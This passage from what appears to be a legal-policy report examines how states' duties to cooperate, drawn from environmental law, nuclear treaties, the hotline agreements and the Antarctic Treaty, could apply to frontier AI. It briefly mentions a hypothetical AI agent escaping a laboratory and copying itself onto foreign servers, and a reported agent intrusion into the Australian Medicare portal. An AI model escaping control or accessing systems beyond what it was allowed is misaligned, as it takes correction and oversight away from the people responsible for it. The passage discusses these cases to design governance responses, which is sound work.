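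The tribunal refused because it did not consider the matter urgent enough, according to a press release from ITLOS. But it called the duty to cooperate a "fundamental principle" in preventing marine pollution, and ordered the two governments to begin consultations at once. Through these consultations, the governments had to exchange further information about the possible consequences for the Irish Sea, monitor the plant's risks or effects, and devise measures against pollution where appropriate, according to Hansard (2001), the record of the British Parliament. Britain sent its first report to the tribunal two weeks later, and the plant went ahead.

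In a declaration attached to the ITLOS order, seven judges gave the "almost complete lack of cooperation" between the two governments as the main reason for their position. They did not need to decide who was right about the danger. A court that took the same approach to a disputed training run would let the run continue and order the governments to exchange test results and work out precautions.

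The precedent has limits. Britain and Ireland were both parties to the Law of the Sea Convention, which has specific articles on cooperation and gave the tribunal the power to issue orders, but no treaty does the same for AI.

### Negotiating without having to agree

In the 1950s France planned to divert water from Lake Lanoux, in the Pyrenees, through a power station and return an equal amount to the river before it reached Spain. Spain argued that France needed its consent. In 1957 an arbitral tribunal held that France had to consult Spain and take its interests into account, but did not need its consent. The tribunal also gave examples of bad faith, such as breaking off talks without justification, causing abnormal delays and systematically refusing to consider the other side's proposals.

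Suppose a group of governments proposed that no company should train a model with more than a certain number of FLOP. A state of origin with a duty to cooperate could not leave the proposal unanswered for two years. It would have to meet the other governments, consider their proposed limit and explain its objections, but it could then still refuse the limit. It might offer an alternative, such as early notice of very large training runs.

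States are bound to do more only if they have made a more specific promise. In 1996 the International Court of Justice held that Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges states to pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament in good faith and bring them to a conclusion. Thirty years later, they have not concluded them. A duty to negotiate can make it harder for governments to ignore a problem, but it cannot make them willing to solve it.

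### The climate opinion of 2025

In 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what international law requires of states on climate change. The Court's opinion, issued on 23 July 2025, is not binding, but all fifteen judges supported it, as the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's *The International Court of Justice confirms the obligations and consequences* points out.

The *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (UN General Assembly, 2025, full text) holds that states have a customary duty to cooperate to protect the environment, alongside their duty of prevention. The Court relies on the Charter, the 1970 declaration, many environmental instruments and state practice. It also gives the practical reason that states acting separately may achieve nothing meaningful. Foster, in *The "Duty To Cooperate"*, calls the recognition of this duty in relation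 to climate change a "breakthrough moment".

The Court described the duty in more detail than earlier cases had. Cooperation must be "sustained and continuous", so attending a single conference is not enough. States do not have to conclude treaties, but they must make good-faith efforts to find suitable forms of collective action. They have some choice of means, but they may not claim that their efforts are purely voluntary and therefore beyond scrutiny. The Court added that the customary duties are a standard for judging whether existing treaties still serve their purpose or whether states must do more, including by accepting new treaty obligations.

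The Court described the required diligence as "stringent" and called for heightened vigilance. A state must regulate private operators and sometimes also notify and consult other states. The Court thought notification and consultation particularly warranted when a change in a government's policy would significantly affect collective efforts.

Lawyers disagree about how much the phrase "common concern" contributes to a duty to cooperate. Uhm (2025), in *The ICJ Gives 'Common Concern' Principle Legal Teeth*, counts eleven uses of the phrase and argues that the Court has affirmed it as a legal principle with concrete implications. Her best evidence is a passage in which the Court calls climate change a common concern and immediately adds that cooperation is "a pressing need and a legal obligation".

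Uhm reads too much into that passage. The Court had established the customary duty to cooperate much earlier in the opinion, without using the phrase "common concern". Elsewhere, the Court mentions common concern to explain why the General Assembly's question was so broad and why states need to share technical knowledge. None of these passages makes common concern an independent source of obligations.

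The same is true of the Court's ruling that any state may object to a breach of the customary duties to protect the climate. The Court based this ruling on the interest that all states have in "global environmental commons" such as the atmosphere and the high seas. It quoted "common concern" only when discussing the climate treaties, whose parties owe their obligations to one another. Under either kind of obligation, an uninjured state can demand that the breach stop but cannot claim compensation for itself.

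### What could carry over to AI

Some of the Court's findings depend on facts about the climate. It called for stringent diligence because science had "indisputably established" the character of the risk, and because every state both contributes to climate change and suffers from it. It could tell states to cooperate on concrete emission targets because the parties to the Paris Agreement had already agreed on a temperature goal. Other findings rest on general law and are easier to apply to AI.

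| Finding in the climate opinion | What the Court relied on | Value for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| States have a customary duty to cooperate | The UN Charter, environmental instruments and state practice | An analogy, since AI has no comparable body of instruments |
| Due diligence is stringent | Settled science and a risk that every state shares | Weak for loss of control, stronger where tests show that a model can help to make weapons |
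| States must regulate private operators | The general standard of due diligence | Applies wherever the duty of prevention covers AI |
| States must actively seek scientific information | The general standard of due diligence | Supports testing models and investigating incidents |
| States must cooperate on concrete targets | The temperature goal of the Paris Agreement | None until states agree on a limit |
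| Any state may object to a breach | The common interest in the atmosphere and the high seas | Doubtful, since models and data centres are not commons |

The biggest obstacle, shown in the first row, is that the Court relied on the 1970 declaration only so far as many environmental instruments express the same duty. States have been producing such instruments for more than fifty years but have only just begun to do so for AI. A careful lawyer would therefore argue for a general duty under the Charter, admit that its content is uncertain, and use the climate opinion to show how detailed such a duty can become once states have developed it.

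In the UN General Assembly text, the Court also held that the standards for judging a government's diligence may come from non-binding texts. If the home states of the main developers endorsed a common testing procedure without making it binding, a court could still use the procedure to assess the diligence of a government that ignored it.

The Court also held that a state outside the climate treaties may be able to meet its customary duties by cooperating in an equivalent way, but if it does not, it has the full burden of showing that its policies comply. A similar rule would be valuable if a leading AI state refused to join an AI treaty. But the Court relied on the fact that the general practice of states already followed the climate treaties, so an AI treaty with twenty parties would not put the same burden on an outsider.

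### Malta's second proposal

The phrase "common concern" came into use through a Maltese proposal about "common heritage". On 9 September 1988, twenty-one years after Pardo's speech about the seabed, Malta asked the General Assembly for a declaration "proclaiming climate as part of the common heritage of mankind", according to the title of the UN General Assembly's *Request for the inclusion of an additional item in the agenda* (1988). A law professor, David Attard, had inspired the idea, according to Climate Home News. Malta's foreign minister, Ċensu Tabone, told the Assembly of an urgent need to "conserve climate in the interests of mankind".

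Malta's first draft resolution for the UN General Assembly, *Conservation of climate as part of the common heritage of mankind* (1988), is dated 26 October. Less than four weeks later, Malta submitted a revised draft titled *Protection of global climate for present and future generations of mankind* (1988). On 6 December the Assembly adopted a resolution under the new title. In it, the Assembly recognised climate change as a "common concern of mankind" but still welcomed Malta's initiative under its old name.

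The Assembly changed the object as well as the status, applying its wording to the problem of climate change rather than to the climate itself, as Malta had wanted. If the climate had become common heritage in the full sense, states could have argued that an international body should manage the use of the atmosphere and that poorer countries should share in the proceeds. Much of the world's industry would have come under that body, because power stations and factories release gases into the atmosphere. Governments were not going to give up authority over their own coal mines and forests.

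The concept of common concern dropped the claims to international ownership and management but kept the reason to cooperate. A government could no longer dismiss criticism of its emissions as interference in its internal affairs. The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity likewise combined sovereign rights over genetic resources with a preamble that calls the conservation of biological diversity a common concern.

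The drawback of the compromise was that the resolution created no authority that could make states reduce their emissions. It gave them a reason to cooperate, but anything more, including the climate and biodiversity funds, had to come from later negotiations.

### Cottier's three duties

In *The Principle of Common Concern of Humankind*, the Swiss trade lawyer Thomas Cottier (2021) tries to turn common concern into a principle with definite obligations. Treaties on climate, biodiversity and crop diversity all use the phrase, he notes, yet species continue to disappear and most countries have failed to deal effectively with global warming. He attributes much of this to a lack of reciprocity. A state that opens its market gets access to other markets in return, but cutting emissions benefits every country, including those that do nothing, so each government is tempted to wait for the others.

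Ahmad and Bogdanova (2025), in *Sovereignty Strikes Back*, summarise Cottier's remedy, which they helped to develop as his doctoral students. It has three parts, which they call cooperation, "homework" and unilateral responses:

- **Cooperation.** States must consult openly and in good faith, set up institutions capable of solving the problem, and carry out on time what they have agreed.
- **Homework.** Each state must act within its own jurisdiction.
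- **Unilateral responses.** States may, and in some cases should, use their own laws and economic power to make others comply.

Cottier's example of the third part is the European Union's decision to extend its emissions trading system to all civil flights to and from its territory. The measure was highly controversial, but it eventually led other governments to negotiate at the International Civil Aviation Organization.

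Cottier also sets a threshold, since almost any problem could otherwise qualify. A problem must cross borders, require collective action and be likely to damage global peace, stability or welfare. States would settle which problems qualify through a process of claims and responses. Cottier mentions cyberspace, information technology and big data as fields that states can no longer regulate within their own borders, but leaves them for others to explore.

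For AI, a state's homework would be to supervise its developers and make them secure their model weights, which the duty of prevention already supports to some extent. If a country does not supervise its laboratories, another state might respond unilaterally, for example by refusing to sell it advanced chips or by barring its models from the market. This part of the theory goes well beyond the ordinary duty to cooperate.

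### Doubts about the principle

Ahmad and Bogdanova do not claim that Cottier's principle is already law. They acknowledge that no international legal instrument yet contains a duty to cooperate based on a recognised common concern, although scholars broadly agree that the two are linked. States now owe such a duty only in specific fields, under a treaty or customary rule. A government therefore cannot demand cooperation on a new problem merely by calling it a common concern.

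During the International Law Commission's work on protecting the atmosphere, its rapporteur, Shinya Murase, proposed calling atmospheric degradation a "common concern of humankind". In 2015 the Commission preferred "a pressing concern of the international community as a whole", because it considered the legal consequences of "common concern" unclear. It accepted Murase's phrase in its final guidelines of 2021, but only in the preamble. The commentary explains that the phrase identifies a problem on which the entire international community needs to cooperate. It adds that the phrase does not in itself create rights or obligations, and in particular does not entail obligations erga omnes, which any state could invoke.

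The guidelines do oblige states to cooperate, "as appropriate", to protect the atmosphere, but in a separate provision, Guideline 8. The Commission thus accepted both the concern and the duty without deriving one from the other. The Court did much the same four years later. It went further by ruling that states owe their climate duties to everyone, but it based the customary part of that ruling on the nature of the atmosphere. Sceptics therefore still have the better legal argument when they say that common concern is neither a customary rule nor a reason to let every state complain.

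Unilateral responses also face a political objection. Starrenburg (2024), in *Striking a balance between local and global interests*, discusses critics who see universal legal concepts as an extension of imperial power, and others who argue that talk of common interests excludes those who disagree with the standards. The criticism would have considerable force if the United States withheld chips from China in the name of humanity while letting its own companies train larger models without serious supervision, because it would be disciplining another state without meeting its own obligations.

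Cottier himself observes that trade, investment and nuclear arms reductions made progress because each side received something from the other, and that none relied on common concern. Frontier AI may be closer to these fields than to climate change. If the American and Chinese governments each fear an accident in the other country's laboratories, both gain from a bargain in which each accepts some supervision. Common concern would be more useful to countries outside the bargain, which face the danger but have no laboratories they could offer to restrict.

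### Which AI dangers would qualify?

Declaring AI as a whole a common concern would be a mistake, because the term covers spam filters and translation software as well as frontier models, and negotiations would soon extend to jobs, copyright and access to chips. Two dangers fit the idea much better. One is loss of control over a frontier system, meaning that neither its developer nor any government can stop or correct it. The other is misuse of a frontier model to kill very large numbers of people, for example with a pathogen that spreads between countries. Both would meet Cottier's threshold if they are real possibilities, because a state cannot protect itself against them by regulating only its own companies.

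A declaration should name these dangers without giving the technology itself any status, much as the General Assembly shifted its subject from the climate to climate change. Other governments would gain a recognised interest in how the state of origin deals with the dangers, but no claim to the models or the data centres.

Compute and weights could still fall within the common concern when they affect the danger. Ahmad and Bogdanova argue that a narrower issue shares the status of the main problem to the extent that they are connected. On this view, the theft of weights from a model that can help design pathogens would concern all states, while the theft of a translation model would not. But their own example is the transfer of low-carbon technology to developing countries, which they treat as part of the climate problem. Developing countries could similarly argue that a common concern about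 AI includes access to the tools for testing and defending against it, so even a narrow definition would not keep every claim to assistance out of the negotiations.

### Who could recognise the concern?

The General Assembly, which has been passing resolutions on AI since 2024, could recognise these dangers in a single paragraph of a resolution, as it did with climate change. Like other Assembly resolutions, that resolution would be at most evidence of customary international law, and weak evidence without the support of the leading AI states.

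States could also use the phrase in the preamble of a treaty, where it would guide how the treaty's obligations are interpreted. On climate change, states went from the 1988 resolution to a framework convention in less than four years. The Security Council could go further. It could declare a particular AI danger a threat to international peace, as it did with the Ebola outbreak in West Africa in 2014, and then order states to cooperate. But the Council usually acts only once a crisis has begun, and any permanent member can veto its action.

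Companies and scientists cannot give a problem this status, nor can a small group of governments acting for the rest. They can supply the evidence and propose the wording, as Attard and the Maltese government did in 1988.

### A danger that experts dispute

The most obvious objection is that experts disagree about whether loss of control will ever happen. But scientists were still investigating the danger of climate change when the UN General Assembly recognised it as a common concern in 1988, although the scientific basis is much firmer now. In its first draft of the resolution, Malta warned of "severe economic and social consequences". The revised draft in the Assembly's record changed this to "potentially severe" and referred to "emerging evidence" that greenhouse gases could warm the planet. The UN's scientific body on climate change, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, did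 not publish its first report until 1990.

Uncertainty about a danger affects how much states must do about it more than whether they may recognise it. Under the climate opinion, the standard of diligence rises with the probability and seriousness of the harm. A government could therefore have to share information and consult about both dangers, but have to impose strict controls only against the misuse of models to make weapons, where the evidence is better.

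The two sciences also differ in who has access to the evidence. Anyone with the right instrument can measure carbon dioxide in the air, but outside experts often cannot examine a frontier model. Governments could therefore settle part of the dispute by exchanging information or by testing models domestically.

A scientific body would help, but its authority would depend partly on whether governments approve its findings. Governments approve the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's summaries for policymakers line by line, which makes it awkward for them to deny the findings later. The International AI Safety Report brings together comparable evidence on AI, but governments do not approve it in this way.

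### A danger that few states create

The Court stressed that all states contribute to climate change. Only a few countries have frontier AI developers, so one could object that the danger from AI is not shared and that the other countries are merely making demands on those few.

The ozone layer is a useful precedent. When negotiations began in the 1980s, a group of industrialised countries made most of the chemicals that were destroying it, yet the Court describes its protection as an issue of "common concern". It was enough that all countries would have suffered from the damage. States also treat the conservation of biological diversity as a concern of all, although that diversity is distributed very unevenly.

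Countries without frontier laboratories can still add to the danger or help reduce it. A training run may use chips from Taiwan, made with Dutch machines, in a data centre in the Gulf. Someone in another country may steal the weights or misuse the finished model. The duty to cooperate would apply to all the governments concerned, although the state of origin would have to do the most.

The small number of frontier developers weakens one reason for cooperation. The Court thought that separate efforts to protect the climate might fail because emissions come from everywhere. If all the dangerous AI laboratories were in one country, its government could deal with most of the problem alone, and the duty of prevention would be enough. But frontier developers are in several countries, and each government can argue that restraint at home would only give the lead to a rival. Cooperation is therefore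 necessary even among a few states, though it should be easier to organise than cooperation on the climate because fewer states need to take part.

It should also be easier to establish who is responsible for harm from frontier AI than for climate harm. In the climate opinion, the Court had to explain how to deal with harm from the combined emissions of many states. A frontier model usually has one main developer and one or two states with authority over it, although it may be hard to prove which model was involved.

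### What cooperation would require in practice

Suppose an AI agent escaped from a laboratory and copied itself to servers in several countries. The duty of prevention and the duty to cooperate would together give those countries a good argument that the state of origin must warn them quickly and tell them how to recognise the copies. Those countries would have to respond in good faith, for example by preserving evidence and helping to trace other copies. None of this would oblige the developer to hand over the original weights.

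Cooperation before an accident is harder to demand. If a planned training run carried a serious risk for other countries, the government would owe them much the same consultations as the duty of prevention requires, with similar protection for secrets. A state that hosts a data centre for a foreign developer should exchange safety information with the developer's home state. The general duty would not oblige either state to admit international inspectors.

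Governments might also have to give notice before withdrawing important safeguards. If several states had agreed to test models before release, the climate opinion suggests that a state planning to drop its tests should consult the others first. This argument depends on a joint effort that the withdrawal would disrupt, so it would become stronger as states began to coordinate their rules.

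## Which safety duties have states accepted without sharing benefits or control?

States have accepted quite demanding safety duties without sharing profits or putting an international body in charge. Examples include duties under two treaties on nuclear power, two agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, and the Antarctic Treaty. They range from keeping a telegraph line working to letting a rival's inspectors into every building.

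### Five months after Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced nothing until the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. On 26 September, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked nuclear body, adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), which requires states to report such accidents promptly. It entered into force on 27 October, thirty days after three states had consented to be bound by it.

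Article 1 of the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) defines which accidents the convention covers. The accident must involve a reactor or another listed nuclear activity, public or private, under the state's jurisdiction or control. It must release radioactive material or be likely to. The material must also have crossed a border, or be liable to cross one, in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

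The government must then "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the states that may be affected what happened, when and where. It must promptly follow up with the cause, the make-up of the release, the weather, the monitoring results and the protective measures taken. It need only send the data it has at the time, and it may send them in confidence. Every party must keep a contact point available around the clock.

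The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident does not require states to report accidents whose contamination stays inside the country or accidents with nuclear weapons. It does cover reactors "wherever located", including those on submarines. Under Article 3, states "may" report other accidents, and the five recognised nuclear powers declared in 1986 that they would do so voluntarily. The convention sets no numerical threshold for a significant accident, so the government that has the accident makes the first judgment. A state can opt out of arbitration and the International Court of Justice when it joins. More than 120 states have joined, including all five of those nuclear powers.

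The hardest test came on 11 March 2011, when a tsunami cut the power at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant and three reactors melted down. Japan's regulator reported to the IAEA the same day, but details came more slowly. Yukiya Amano, the agency's director general and a former Japanese diplomat, publicly asked for better information and flew to Tokyo within a week. On 4 April the plant's operator began releasing about 10,000 tonnes of slightly radioactive water into the Pacific to make room for far more contaminated water. South Korea protested that nobody had warned it. Japan denied breaking any international obligation, but later admitted to the agency that it had not kept its neighbours properly informed.

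Both positions were possible because the convention leaves so much to the notifying state's judgment. Under an AI treaty with the same terms, the United States could have decided that an agent's entry into the Australian Medicare portal was not significant enough to report. It could also have reported only what it knew, which may have been nothing until OpenAI chose to tell it. An AI treaty would need a lower and clearer reporting threshold, and each government would first have to make its developers report to it.

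At the session where they adopted the duty to notify, negotiators also adopted a companion treaty, the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), under which a state can ask others for help in a radiation emergency. The states it asks decide for themselves whether they can help, and may want their costs repaid. This is closer to emergency aid than to sharing the benefits of nuclear power. A state can join either treaty without the other.

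### Peer review for reactors

The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety sets duties that apply before anything goes wrong, unlike notification duties. Governments negotiated it after the fall of communism had exposed the condition of ageing Soviet-designed reactors. They made sure it could not take effect with only states worried about their neighbours' reactors as members. According to the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), it needed 22 ratifications, including 17 from states with a reactor that had run. It reached that number in 1996.

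The duties apply for as long as a state has a civilian nuclear power plant on land, whether or not an accident occurs. The state must pass safety laws, license operators, plan for emergencies and keep its regulator effectively separate from anyone who promotes nuclear power. It must also have older plants reviewed and plan to shut any it cannot bring up to standard, though the timing may take account of the country's energy needs and the economic cost. The IAEA (2024) traces these obligations largely to safety principles it published in 1993, so the parties were binding themselves to what most of their engineers already accepted.

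Article 5 of the *Convention on Nuclear Safety* requires each party to report on what it has done to meet its obligations. Other governments read the report, send written questions and discuss the answers at a review meeting, normally every three years. The convention does not provide for inspectors or penalties, and it does not cover military reactors. In the preamble, the parties reaffirm that responsibility for safety rests with the state that has jurisdiction over the plant. About ninety states have joined. Iran had not joined when it started up its first power reactor in 2011.

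The parties think well of the system. After their first review meeting, they described most of the reports as high quality and recorded that every question had received an answer, according to the IAEA. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found in *Nuclear Safety* that most of the parties that responded to a survey called the convention useful and singled out the duties to build a strong regulator and to write the national report. These are participants' opinions, and for many years the public could not easily check them. It took about two decades for all the parties to publish their reports, according to World Nuclear News' *Greater transparency for nuclear safety convention*.

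Japan had belonged to the Convention on Nuclear Safety from the start, yet at the time of the 2011 Fukushima disaster its nuclear regulator was still part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, despite rounds of peer review. Japan created a separate regulator in 2012.

Fukushima also led to the one serious attempt to make the convention stricter. Switzerland proposed a binding amendment that would require builders to design new plants to avoid releases that contaminate the surrounding land for years, and operators to use the same objective to find improvements for existing plants. In 2014 the parties agreed to hold a conference on the amendment. The United States and Russia were among those against it. Opponents worried about the cost of refitting old reactors, and argued that an amendment binding only the states that ratified it would leave the parties with two sets of rules. The conference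 met in Vienna in February 2015 but could not agree on the amendment. The parties instead unanimously adopted a non-binding declaration with similar aims for new reactors and softer wording for old ones, and agreed to cover it in their national reports.

A similar treaty on frontier AI could require each home state to create a competent supervisor and explain to other governments how it supervises. No state would have to reveal model weights. But nuclear regulators could judge one another's reports against decades of shared engineering practice, and AI regulators have much less of it. The Swiss proposal also suggests that governments will accept questions about their safety rules long before they let other states set those rules.

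### Two rivals and a teleprinter

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a small safety duty by separating it from a much larger bargain over disarmament. They had been discussing ways to prevent an accidental war since the 1950s. In July 1962 the Soviet Union proposed better communications between heads of government, but only as part of its plan for general disarmament. After the Cuban missile crisis that October, the United States suggested in December that such measures could be adopted separately. In June 1963 the two governments signed the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963), better known as the hotline agreement.

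The duty is very narrow. Each government must keep its end of the line working and promptly deliver incoming messages to its leader. Neither has to send a message, answer one or tell the truth. The link is for emergencies, and the United States had thought it undesirable to specify them all in advance.

The annex carefully divided the burden between the two sides. The main telegraph circuit ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. The Americans paid for the stretch from Washington to London, the Soviets for the stretch from Moscow to Helsinki, and they split the cost of the rest. They exchanged teleprinters free of charge so that each could receive messages in the other's language, and the Soviet Union paid for encoding machines from the United States. Each side prepared the key tapes for the messages it sent. They transferred a good deal of equipment,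 but only what the link needed.

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union accepted further safety duties. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) explains that even elaborate precautions could not rule out a technical malfunction, a human failure or an unauthorised action. Under the agreement, each side must immediately notify the other of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. The side that owns the weapon must try to make it harmless. Each side must also report unidentified objects detected by its missile warning systems if they could create such a risk, and give advance notice of missile launches that will go beyond its territory in the other's direction.

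Each side also undertook to improve its own safeguards against accidents, but only "as it deems necessary". The agreement does not limit weapons or provide inspectors.

The hotline has a good record. The United States used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967 to prevent misunderstanding about its fleet in the Mediterranean, and the link was used again during the 1973 war. The two governments modernised it three times between 1971 and 1988. They also signed a common understanding on the 1971 agreement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’*. In a 1988 agreement, reproduced by Russian Life (2009), they reaffirmed the 1971 agreement's obligations and extended advance notice to all launches of long-range ballistic missiles. When Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, it said it would keep sending those launch notices.

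The duty to report accidents is harder to assess because both governments kept most of the evidence secret. In November 1979, a training program caused American warning screens to show a massive Soviet attack. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Jimmy Carter to complain about the danger, which suggests that he was not satisfied with whatever Washington had told him. It is debatable whether the agreement covered this kind of false alarm.

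No other country had to approve these agreements or received anything for them, although every country gained from a lower risk of nuclear war. They are the closest precedent for the AI incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026. One difference is that a military usually knows when something has happened to one of its missiles, whereas OpenAI did not discover its agent's intrusion into the Medicare portal for nearly eight weeks. A government cannot use a hotline to report an incident it does not know about.

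### Inspectors on the ice

By the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Chile and Britain overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union made no claims but insisted they had grounds to. *To the Ends of the Earth* (2016), a report from the South African Institute of International Affairs, attributes the Antarctic Treaty to Cold War pressure and the failure to settle these claims. Twelve governments signed the treaty in Washington on 1 December 1959.

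Under Article IV of the United Nations' *The Antarctic Treaty* (1961), no party gives up its territorial claim or recognises anyone else's, and nothing anyone does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim. Setting the claims aside let the parties accept strict rules. They banned military bases, manoeuvres, weapons tests and nuclear explosions. Each must give the others advance notice of its expeditions and stations, and of any military personnel it sends to support research.

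The Antarctic Treaty lets its original signatories, and later parties that do substantial research in Antarctica, send observers to check compliance. The observers have "complete freedom of access at any time" to every station in Antarctica, and to ships and aircraft loading or unloading there. They work for their own governments, which alone have jurisdiction over them. The treaty did not create an international inspectorate, and a dispute can go to the International Court of Justice only if every party to the dispute agrees.

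The parties also exchange scientific plans and staff, as far as practicable, and make their results freely available. Knowledge is a benefit, so the treaty does include some benefit-sharing alongside its safety duties. But this clause covers research that scientists mostly wanted to publish anyway, and it gives nobody a share of revenue.

Membership of the Antarctic Treaty has grown steadily, reaching 56 parties by late 2023 according to the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2023), though SAIIA counted only 29 with a vote. American observers visited Soviet stations as early as 1964. Governments have carried out dozens of inspections since. They have typically found poor waste disposal or fuel storage, and have found no hidden military base. But inspections are expensive, and some stations go many years without one.

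The duty to admit inspectors under the Antarctic Treaty is by far the most intrusive of these duties, but its location made it much easier to accept than inspection of AI laboratories would be. Most of the parties did not recognise anyone's sovereignty over the stations, and the stations held few secrets. Inspectors can check a station for weapons without reading the scientists' notes. AI laboratories are on undisputed national territory, and inspectors could only check what a frontier model can do by testing the model, whose weights are among the company's most valuable secrets.

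### Malaysia's challenge

On 29 September 1982 Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir bin Mohamad, told the UN General Assembly that Antarctica belonged to the international community. He said the UN should administer it, or the countries already there should act as trustees for the rest. Governments had just finished negotiating the seabed regime, and Malaysia wanted them to deal next with Antarctica, the largest uninhabited land on Earth.

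*The Antarctica Question in the United Nations* (Hayashi, 1986) describes the debate that followed. Hayashi was a legal counsellor at the UN mission of Japan, a treaty party, and his sympathy for the treaty shows, but he sets out both sides. Malaysia called the treaty's two classes of membership undemocratic, because most countries could not afford the research required for a vote. Pakistan described the territorial claims as a relic of colonialism. Zambia wanted the full set of common heritage elements, from joint management to shared benefits. In 1985 the Organization of African Unity declared the continent a common heritage. The Antarctic Sun, the newspaper of the US Antarctic programme, summarises the critics' three objections to the treaty: it excluded some nations, covered every activity on the continent and was not accountable to any other body.

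The Antarctic Treaty's defenders replied that the seabed had had no legal regime, whereas Antarctica already had a working one. Australia thought that common heritage was about development, which made it a poor fit for such a fragile place. Britain had the best argument, which was that the voting parties' decisions almost always restricted what those parties themselves could do, so nobody outside the group lost anything.

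That was true of the bans on weapons and most of the environmental rules, but less clearly true of minerals. The voting parties were then negotiating a mining regime, which would determine who got valuable resources. They insisted that they did not intend to keep the resources for themselves, but Malaysia had good reason to want more than an assurance.

Malaysia easily won its votes on Antarctica at the United Nations. In December 1985 the General Assembly affirmed, by 92 votes to none, that any exploitation of Antarctica should be internationally managed and its benefits shared equitably. When the roll was called, the Antarctic Treaty parties answered "not participating", according to The Press' *All should benefit from Ice—U.N* (1985). Two years later, 100 states voted to call for a halt to the minerals talks until all states could take part. None voted against and 44 delegations did not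 participate, as *Consensus on Antarctica* reports. The treaty parties continued the talks and adopted a minerals convention in 1988.

According to Beck (2017) in *Antarctica and the United Nations*, the UN debates mainly reaffirmed the treaty system that Malaysia had set out to replace. The General Assembly could not bind the treaty parties, and it had no stations or aircraft to run the continent without them. The claimant states would never have accepted common ownership of land they regarded as theirs.

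Malaysia's own side was also divided. India had tried to put Antarctica on the UN's agenda in the 1950s, but by the mid-1980s it had a vote under the treaty, as did Brazil, China and Uruguay. India and Argentina opposed Malaysia's 1984 proposal for a special UN committee, which kept the non-aligned countries from endorsing it. The treaty parties meanwhile let non-voting members observe their meetings, which weakened the charge of secrecy.

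Australia and France then refused to ratify the minerals convention, and in 1991 the parties signed the Madrid Protocol, which bans mining and so removed the prospect of mining wealth. *If you can't beat 'em, join 'em* (Chiang, Ferrar and colleagues, 2012), a student report that draws on Malaysian scholarship, describes the protocol as a good way for Malaysia to end its campaign. New Zealand offered Malaysian scientists the use of its base, and they began research in 1999. In 2005 Malaysia itself proposed the changes that took Antarctica off the General Assembly's regular agenda, according to *The United Nations and Antarctica, 2005* (Beck, 2006). Malaysia joined the treaty on 31 October 2011 as a member without a vote, according to *Malaysia Reaffirms Its Commitment on Antarctica* (MOSTI, 2014), a statement from its science ministry.

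The campaign's demands for a share were strongest while the treaty parties were negotiating over resources, and faded after they agreed to leave the resources in the ground. If a few AI powers agreed only to restrain and check their own developers, they could give the British answer to anyone who objected, but not if they also decided which countries may buy advanced chips or train frontier models.

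### Why nobody asked for a price

These safety duties take nothing from outsiders. A country without reactors loses nothing when its neighbour has to report an accident, so it has nothing to demand compensation for. By contrast, a seabed regime that let a few companies take the nodules would have left less for everyone else.

The main burden also falls on the states that run the activity, as is obvious with the hotline. The nuclear safety convention needed 17 states with reactors to join before it could enter into force, and the Antarctic Treaty reserved decisions for governments that do research there. The states that wrote the rules therefore expected to be bound by them. This probably made them more cautious, but it meant they did not have to offer anyone something in return for consent.

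Finally, each party gains when the others comply. An accident at one nuclear plant can turn voters against reactors everywhere, and a false alarm in Moscow endangers Washington. In Antarctica, each government could do without a military base as long as its rivals had none. Parliament of Australia (2021) adds that members need scientific programmes there to establish their good faith, which gives even rivals a reason to cooperate.

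This mutual gain matters most, because it gives states a reason to comply even where no court can make them. But the gain depends on governments believing that the danger from frontier AI is real. If the US or Chinese government doesn't believe this, it will see a duty to supervise its own laboratories as a concession and want something in return.

### Are these duties weak because nothing was exchanged?

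A sceptic could say that these duties are weak because states were offered little in return. The notification convention lets a government decide what is significant enough to report, the nuclear safety convention has no inspectors, and the hotline agreement does not oblige anyone to answer a call. Perhaps governments would have accepted stronger duties if they had been offered more.

The history of Soviet-designed reactors gives this argument some support. States accepted a general duty to supervise without payment, but closing a particular plant that a poor country needed for electricity took financial help. Under the nuclear safety convention, a state must plan to close a plant that it cannot make safe, but it has wide discretion over when. Western governments that wanted the remaining reactors at Chernobyl shut promised Ukraine financial help in 1995 instead of relying on that duty, and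 the last reactor closed in 2000.

By contrast, the parties to the Antarctic Treaty accepted inspections at any time and a complete ban on military activity without being paid. The United States, a leading opponent of the Swiss amendment, could afford to refit its reactors. It objected to the rule itself and to the way an amendment would have worked, so the amendment's failure does not show that it failed for lack of payment. In Resolution 1540, the Security Council likewise imposed firm duties concerning weapons of mass destruction on every state and offered nothing in return.

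The strength of these duties seems to depend much more on what they cost the state that accepts them:

| Duty | Cost to the state that accepts it | How strict it is |
|---|---|---|
| Report a reactor accident | Embarrassment, and perhaps lost trade | Immediate notice, with much discretion over what is significant |
| Supervise reactors and report on them | A competent regulator and some awkward questions | Broad rules, without inspection or penalties |
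| Refit old reactors to a common design rule | Possibly very large sums | Refused as a binding duty |
| Warn a rival of a nuclear weapons accident | Admitting a dangerous failure | Immediate notice, without verification |
| Keep Antarctica free of weapons | Military options that few governments needed | A complete ban, with inspection at any time |

States will accept a burdensome duty without compensation if they expect the other side's promise to outweigh the burden. Few admissions to a rival are harder than having lost control of a nuclear weapon, yet the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to make it because silence could have been fatal.

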